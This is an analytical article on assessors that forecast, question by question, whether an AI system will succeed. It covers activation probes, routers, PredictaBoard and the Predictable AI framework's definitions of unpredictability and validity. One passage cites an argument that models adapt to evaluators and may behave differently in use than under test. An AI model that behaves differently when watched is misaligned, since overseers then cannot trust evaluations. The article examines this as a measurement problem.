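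They tested probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with three levels of reasoning effort. The model made five attempts at each mathematics question, and its most frequent answer counted. The last three columns give AUROCs:

| Reasoning effort | Answers right | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Words of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
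| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The last column shows the results for a very basic assessor, a linear model that used only the words in the question. The linear probe beat it at every level, but both got worse as the language model reasoned for longer and made fewer mistakes, so the decline isn't specific to probes. One possible reason is that the outcome of a long chain of reasoning depends on steps the language model hasn't yet taken when the assessor makes its prediction.

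Lugoloobi and colleagues take the non-linear probe's 0.76 as a sign that the information is still present at high effort, but in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The evidence for this is weak, because the AUROCs are averages over three tests and one of them, AIME 2025, has only 30 questions. The model got 93.3% of those right at high effort, so that part of the average depends on how the probe ranked the two questions the model got wrong.

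Results were less promising on a larger set of 2,975 competition questions, where the probes predicted how often the model would succeed over repeated attempts. From low to high effort, the rank correlation between predicted and actual success rates fell from 0.58 to 0.40 for the linear probe and from 0.44 to 0.11 for the non-linear one. Linear probes could still recover how difficult human students had found the questions, with a correlation of 0.83 at high effort, which suggests that the activations reflected human difficulty much more clearly than the model's own chance of success.

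Even so, probes were accurate enough to help choose between models. On the MATH benchmark, sending each question to the model with the best balance of predicted success and cost matched the strongest model's 92% accuracy at about 70% lower cost. Lugoloobi's team did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics also works on code, so no probe result can be compared with the general-scales study's figures for unseen tasks.

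## Whether every deployed system should have an assessor

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed that every deployed AI system should come with its own assessor. The argument for this is that much of the harm from AI comes from not knowing where a system will fail, which individual test results can reveal but averages can't. The argument also depends on a separate model being better placed to predict those failures than the system itself or the person using it.

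### Would better systems need one?

Developers can also reduce harm by building systems that fail less often. If a system is almost always right, forecasting its few failures may not seem worth the effort.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable the best models are on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and each of 18 models attempted every prompt six times. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of its attempts right. Its estimated chance of getting all four variants in a family right four times each (16 correct answers) was 92.4%. The two figures for Claude Opus 5.5 were 91.2% and 63.0%.

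Whether the remaining failures justify an assessor depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a right answer counts as +1 and a mistake as −99. A system that is right 97.8% of the time then averages −1.2 per question (0.978 − 0.022 × 99), so running it on everything does more harm than good. With a reliable assessor, its owner could still run it on the questions where its chance of success is above 99%. If mistakes do little harm, an assessor for such a system would withhold almost nothing, and the objection holds.

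The failures of very good systems may also be harder to predict. About half of the shortfall in consistency came from prompts that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, where even a perfect assessor could give only a probability. The other half came from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, but failing one prompt in a family was only weak evidence that the model would fail the others. When one of the top 12 models failed any of a family's four prompts, it usually failed only one.

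Other models' results were more informative. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A generic assessor could use that pattern if other systems had already attempted the question or one with the same recognisable difficulty. The type of input also helps predict failure, since 73% of the wrong answers were errors in visual perception. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, so these failure rates are not typical of easy questions.

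### Averages by category

A critic could argue that a table of averages by type of task would be enough without an assessor, even though one overall average is not. *Scout Before You Route* (Milios and Pal, 2026) cites evidence for this view from recent evaluations of routers, the programs that choose a model for each question. The routers scored close to a rule that sends every question in a dataset to the model that does best on that dataset.

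A table of average success rates by category is already a simple assessor, so the dispute is about how detailed the forecasts need to be. The table gives every question in a category the same chance of success, so it would miss a single failing variant among near-identical prompts. More detail does help in forecasting cost. On a mixture of nine benchmarks, Milios and Pal saved 22% by predicting the length of each answer instead of using each benchmark's median length. That result doesn't show how much detail improves forecasts of correctness.

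### The limits and cost of test data

General-purpose systems receive requests that fit no category in their test data. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* gives the example of solving an equation through poetry in Latin. Assessors are less accurate on unfamiliar tasks, although describing questions by the abilities they require makes this drop smaller. A developer can also withhold requests unlike anything in the records. This is safer, but it turns away some of the new requests that people want a general-purpose system to handle.

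Test results may mislead even on familiar tasks. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) argues that AI systems and their developers adapt to what evaluators look for, so a model may behave significantly differently in use than it does under test. An assessor trained only on test results would reproduce the error in its predictions. Records from real use would help correct it, but only for requests whose outcomes somebody can check.

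Collecting records can take a lot of work. For one experiment in *LLM Router* (2026), Varshney, Surla and colleagues ran nine models on 14,469 questions each, which produced about 130,000 answers to mark. Public benchmarks require little extra work, because testers already mark every answer and need only keep the results. For PredictaBoard, Pacchiardi and colleagues took the results of 38 open models from an existing leaderboard.

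Private tasks are harder because a company has to create and mark its own questions. A generic assessor reduces the number of questions each new system must answer, to about 100 if the type of question is familiar. Milios and Pal kept most of their savings with only 20 labelled problems, but they were predicting the length of answers, which a computer can count automatically. Labelling answers as right or wrong often requires a person to judge them.

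Assessors also explain little. *Beyond the high score* notes that the most effective training methods, such as XGBoost, don't inherently show how different features affect the outcome. A passenger might learn that a journey is risky without learning why. Hernández-Orallo and Steffen (2025) reply that predictions are usually easier to check than explanations. Anyone with a list of forecasts and outcomes can score the forecasts with a Brier score, but there is no comparably simple test of whether an explanation is true.

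### Can the system or its user forecast better?

Self-estimates have sometimes been more accurate than assessors, as GPT-3's were on data wrangling, so a developer who cares only about accuracy should use whichever forecast did best on the task. But an assessor can reject a request before the system runs, and the system's persuasive wrong answers can't influence it. PredictaBoard bars assessors from using a model's output partly to prevent that influence, though it lets them use the model's internal activations.

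A system may have no advantage in predicting its own success. Varshney and colleagues used one language model's activations as it read a question to predict whether another model would answer correctly. In several cases, these predictions were better than ones based on the answering model's own activations. Predictions from Qwen3.5-122B's activations had an AUROC of 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4, two closed models whose activations outsiders can't see. The comparison covers only activations from before the model answers, so a self-estimate made afterwards could still be better.

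The other alternative is to rely on users' own predictions, but studies suggest that users forecast poorly. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants tended to overestimate AI agents relative to themselves. They also expected an agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people judge AI by what is difficult for humans. One failure on an easy question made participants distrust the system, and one success on a hard question made them trust it too much. According to the summary in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, participants' forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.25, compared with 0.15 for a calibrated predictor. Answering "50%" every time also scores 0.25. Participants tended to give the AI every task or none, when it would have been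 best to give it only some of them.

Zhou and colleagues describe their earlier study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), in which people's difficulty ratings were good predictors of whether the models of a few years ago would succeed. People made little use of difficulty when they tried to spot the models' errors, but an assessor given the same ratings could have used them.

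Those ratings may be a worse guide to current models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64 across 19 types of question. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for the models. But the researchers wrote the questions to make models fail, so the relationship may differ for ordinary questions.

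Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that people may rely too heavily on a system that has an assessor, mistaking greater safety for complete safety. They expect the benefits to outweigh this risk, but their experiments tested assessors and not the people who would use them.

### From success to validity

Users know things that a test result leaves out, such as what they want. In an example from *Predictable artificial intelligence*, a passenger asks a self-driving car for the shortest way home after a heavy dinner. The car takes a gentler detour because winding roads have made this passenger sick before. The quality of the journey depends on the passenger as well as the car and the road.

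The Predictable AI research programme therefore considers the user as well as the system and the instance. It also replaces success with validity, V, which can be any measure of a good outcome, such as correctness, safety or energy use. Zhou and colleagues first posted their account in October 2023, and the journal version appeared in January 2026.

They define a system's unpredictability, ℚ, as the lowest expected loss that any predictor in a chosen family can reach. With μ for the instance, π for the system and u for the user, the definition is

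ℚ = min over p̂ in F of E[S(p̂(V | μ, π, u), v)]

F is the family of predictors, such as all logistic regressions with at most two features. Each predictor p̂ gives a probability for every possible outcome. S is a loss such as the Brier score, and v is the actual outcome. E averages the loss over the combinations of instance, system and user that occur in practice, and "min" selects the predictor with the lowest average.

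Unpredictability therefore depends on the forecaster and the information they have. Car C, one of the six imaginary cars, is hard to predict from how winding the road is alone, but much easier if the forecaster also knows about the fog. Better features can lower ℚ without any change to the car, but they can't remove the part of it that is due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues also define a validity envelope, the largest part of a system's range of use in which its expected validity is at least ω and the predictor's expected loss is at most σ. Suppose ω is 0.9 and σ is 0.1. A car that arrives safely on 95% of clear days meets both conditions on those days, since always forecasting a 95% chance of safe arrival gives an expected Brier score of about 0.05. If the car arrives safely in fog half the time, at random, foggy journeys fail both conditions. If it always crashes on ice, icy journeys are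 perfectly predictable but fail the first condition.

Both conditions apply to averages, so a set of journeys can meet them even if some of the journeys are risky. The largest qualifying set could include one foggy journey for every eight clear ones, because the overall success rate would still be 90% and the expected loss about 0.07. A passenger on the foggy journey would have only a 50% chance of arriving safely. A reject rule applied to each journey separately avoids this problem.

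### Should predictability come before performance?

*Predictable artificial intelligence* argues in its abstract that predictability "should be prioritised over performance", but the body makes the weaker claim that more predictable systems are preferable if all else is equal. The weaker claim is easy to accept, but it doesn't help anyone choose between a system that performs better and one that is more predictable.

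Predictability alone can't be the goal, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and illustrate it with a language model that sends customer complaints to one of five departments. The five departments are the correct destinations for 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5% of complaints. They define predictability here as the probability that the best predictor correctly predicts whether a complaint will reach the right department.

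Two of their four figures are wrong under that definition. The last column below shows how often a forecaster would be right by always predicting the system's more common outcome:

| System | Complaints sent correctly | Predictability in the paper | Always forecasting the common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses department 4 | 15% | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Chooses at random | 20% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
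| Always right | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always wrong | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A random router is wrong 80% of the time, so always forecasting "wrong" is 80% accurate. The best probability forecast is 0.2 for every complaint, with an expected Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. For the system that always chooses department 4, always forecasting "wrong" is 85% accurate, and a forecaster who reads the complaints might do better. The paper gives 0.70 as the ceiling because it assumes that 30% of the uncertainty is irreducible, but forecasts for the two perfectly predictable systems also exceed it.

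The correction strengthens the case against ranking systems by predictability. Suppose another router is right 70% of the time and nobody can tell which complaints it will get wrong. Its predictability is 0.70, so it would rank below the random router at 0.80, even though it is far more useful. The problem with the random router is that no forecaster can pick out its successes. AUROC shows this, because even the best forecast scores only 0.5.

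The example does support a different point in the paper, that a simple system doesn't necessarily have predictable results. The system that always chooses department 4 is simple and easy to explain, but predicting its successes perfectly requires knowing which complaints belong in department 4, which is part of the original task.

### Scoring the system and assessor together

PredictaBoard avoids rewarding predictable failure by scoring each language model together with its assessor. It progressively withholds questions, starting with those with the lowest predicted chance of success, and plots the model's accuracy on the rest as an accuracy-rejection curve. For a chosen error tolerance, such as 10%, the score is the largest share of questions the model can answer without exceeding that error rate. A model that always fails scores zero, because withholding questions doesn't improve its accuracy.

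Pacchiardi and colleagues give an example in which system A is right 66% of the time and system B only 50%, but it is much easier to predict when B will be right. When few errors can be tolerated, B with its assessor does better, because avoiding A's wrong answers means rejecting many of its right ones.

A is still the better choice for some users. If B's assessor is perfect, B gives 50 right answers per 100 questions and no wrong ones. If A answers everything, it gives 66 right and 34 wrong. A is then better as long as a wrong answer does less than about 0.47 times as much harm as a right answer does good (16 ÷ 34), and its own assessor might raise that limit. Against a system that is right 99% of the time with no pattern to its errors, a perfectly predictable system with 60% accuracy would be better only if a wrong answer did more than 39 times as much harm as a right answer did good. Whether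 predictability or performance matters more therefore depends on the stakes and on how much the systems differ in each.

The first PredictaBoard results also gave little reason to prefer weaker models. The team paired each of 41 language models with 12 simple assessors, making 492 pairs, and tested them on MMLU-Pro. Most assessors performed close to chance, and only a few had an AUROC near 0.7. The best pairs all used models from the top quarter for accuracy. When the required accuracy rose from 80% to 90%, the share of questions a model could answer dropped sharply, and above 95% it was close to zero for every assessor. These assessors would have been almost useless where mistakes are most serious. However, they relied on text embeddings, and later assessors have used better descriptions of the questions.

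### Assessors already in use

The idea has come closest to everyday practice in routers. In a system by Varshney and colleagues at NVIDIA, an open language model reads the question without answering it. A small neural network then acts as an assessor, though it isn't called one, by using that model's activations to estimate each candidate model's chance of success. The router weighs these estimates against price.

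The assessor's average AUROC was 0.856 and its Brier score 0.151 on a pool of 11 leading models, all since superseded. The best of the compared methods that used only the question's text scored 0.804 and 0.176. At its best, the router closed 46% of the gap between the strongest single model and a perfect router, and cost 74% less than using the most expensive model throughout. Processing the questions added less than 1% to the cost.

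Milios and Pal also predict how long each model's answer will be, since users pay for every word of a reasoning model's reasoning. Their router chooses the model with the highest V × p̂ − ĉ, where V here is the value of a right answer, p̂ the predicted chance of success and ĉ the predicted cost. Suppose a small model has a 70% chance of success at a cost of 0.1 cents, and a large one has a 90% chance at 0.5 cents. If a right answer is worth 1 cent, the router chooses the small model, which scores 0.6 against the large model's 0.4. At 5 cents, it chooses the large model, because the scores are then 3.4 for the small model and 4.0 for the large one.

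On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, this router reached 90% of one strong model's accuracy at 49% of the cost of using that model for everything. Assuming a fixed price for each model, instead of predicting answer length, raised the cost to 69%. On BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark, predicting length saved almost nothing because the answers were short and similar in length.

Both routers always choose a model, even when every candidate is likely to fail. For 14% of the questions, none of the 11 models in NVIDIA's pool answered correctly. A router with a reject rule could decline some of these questions or send them to a person, which is closer to the idea in the 2022 paper.

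Some developers already ship predictors of safety. Zhou and colleagues count moderation filters as predictors if they inspect a prompt and estimate whether the model's output would break the rules, and they cite examples from OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. Companies also sell routing as a service. These products don't fully meet the recommendation, because a filter predicts only safety and a router need not show its predictions to the customer. Neither lets the public check, before using a released model, how likely it is to answer a particular question correctly.
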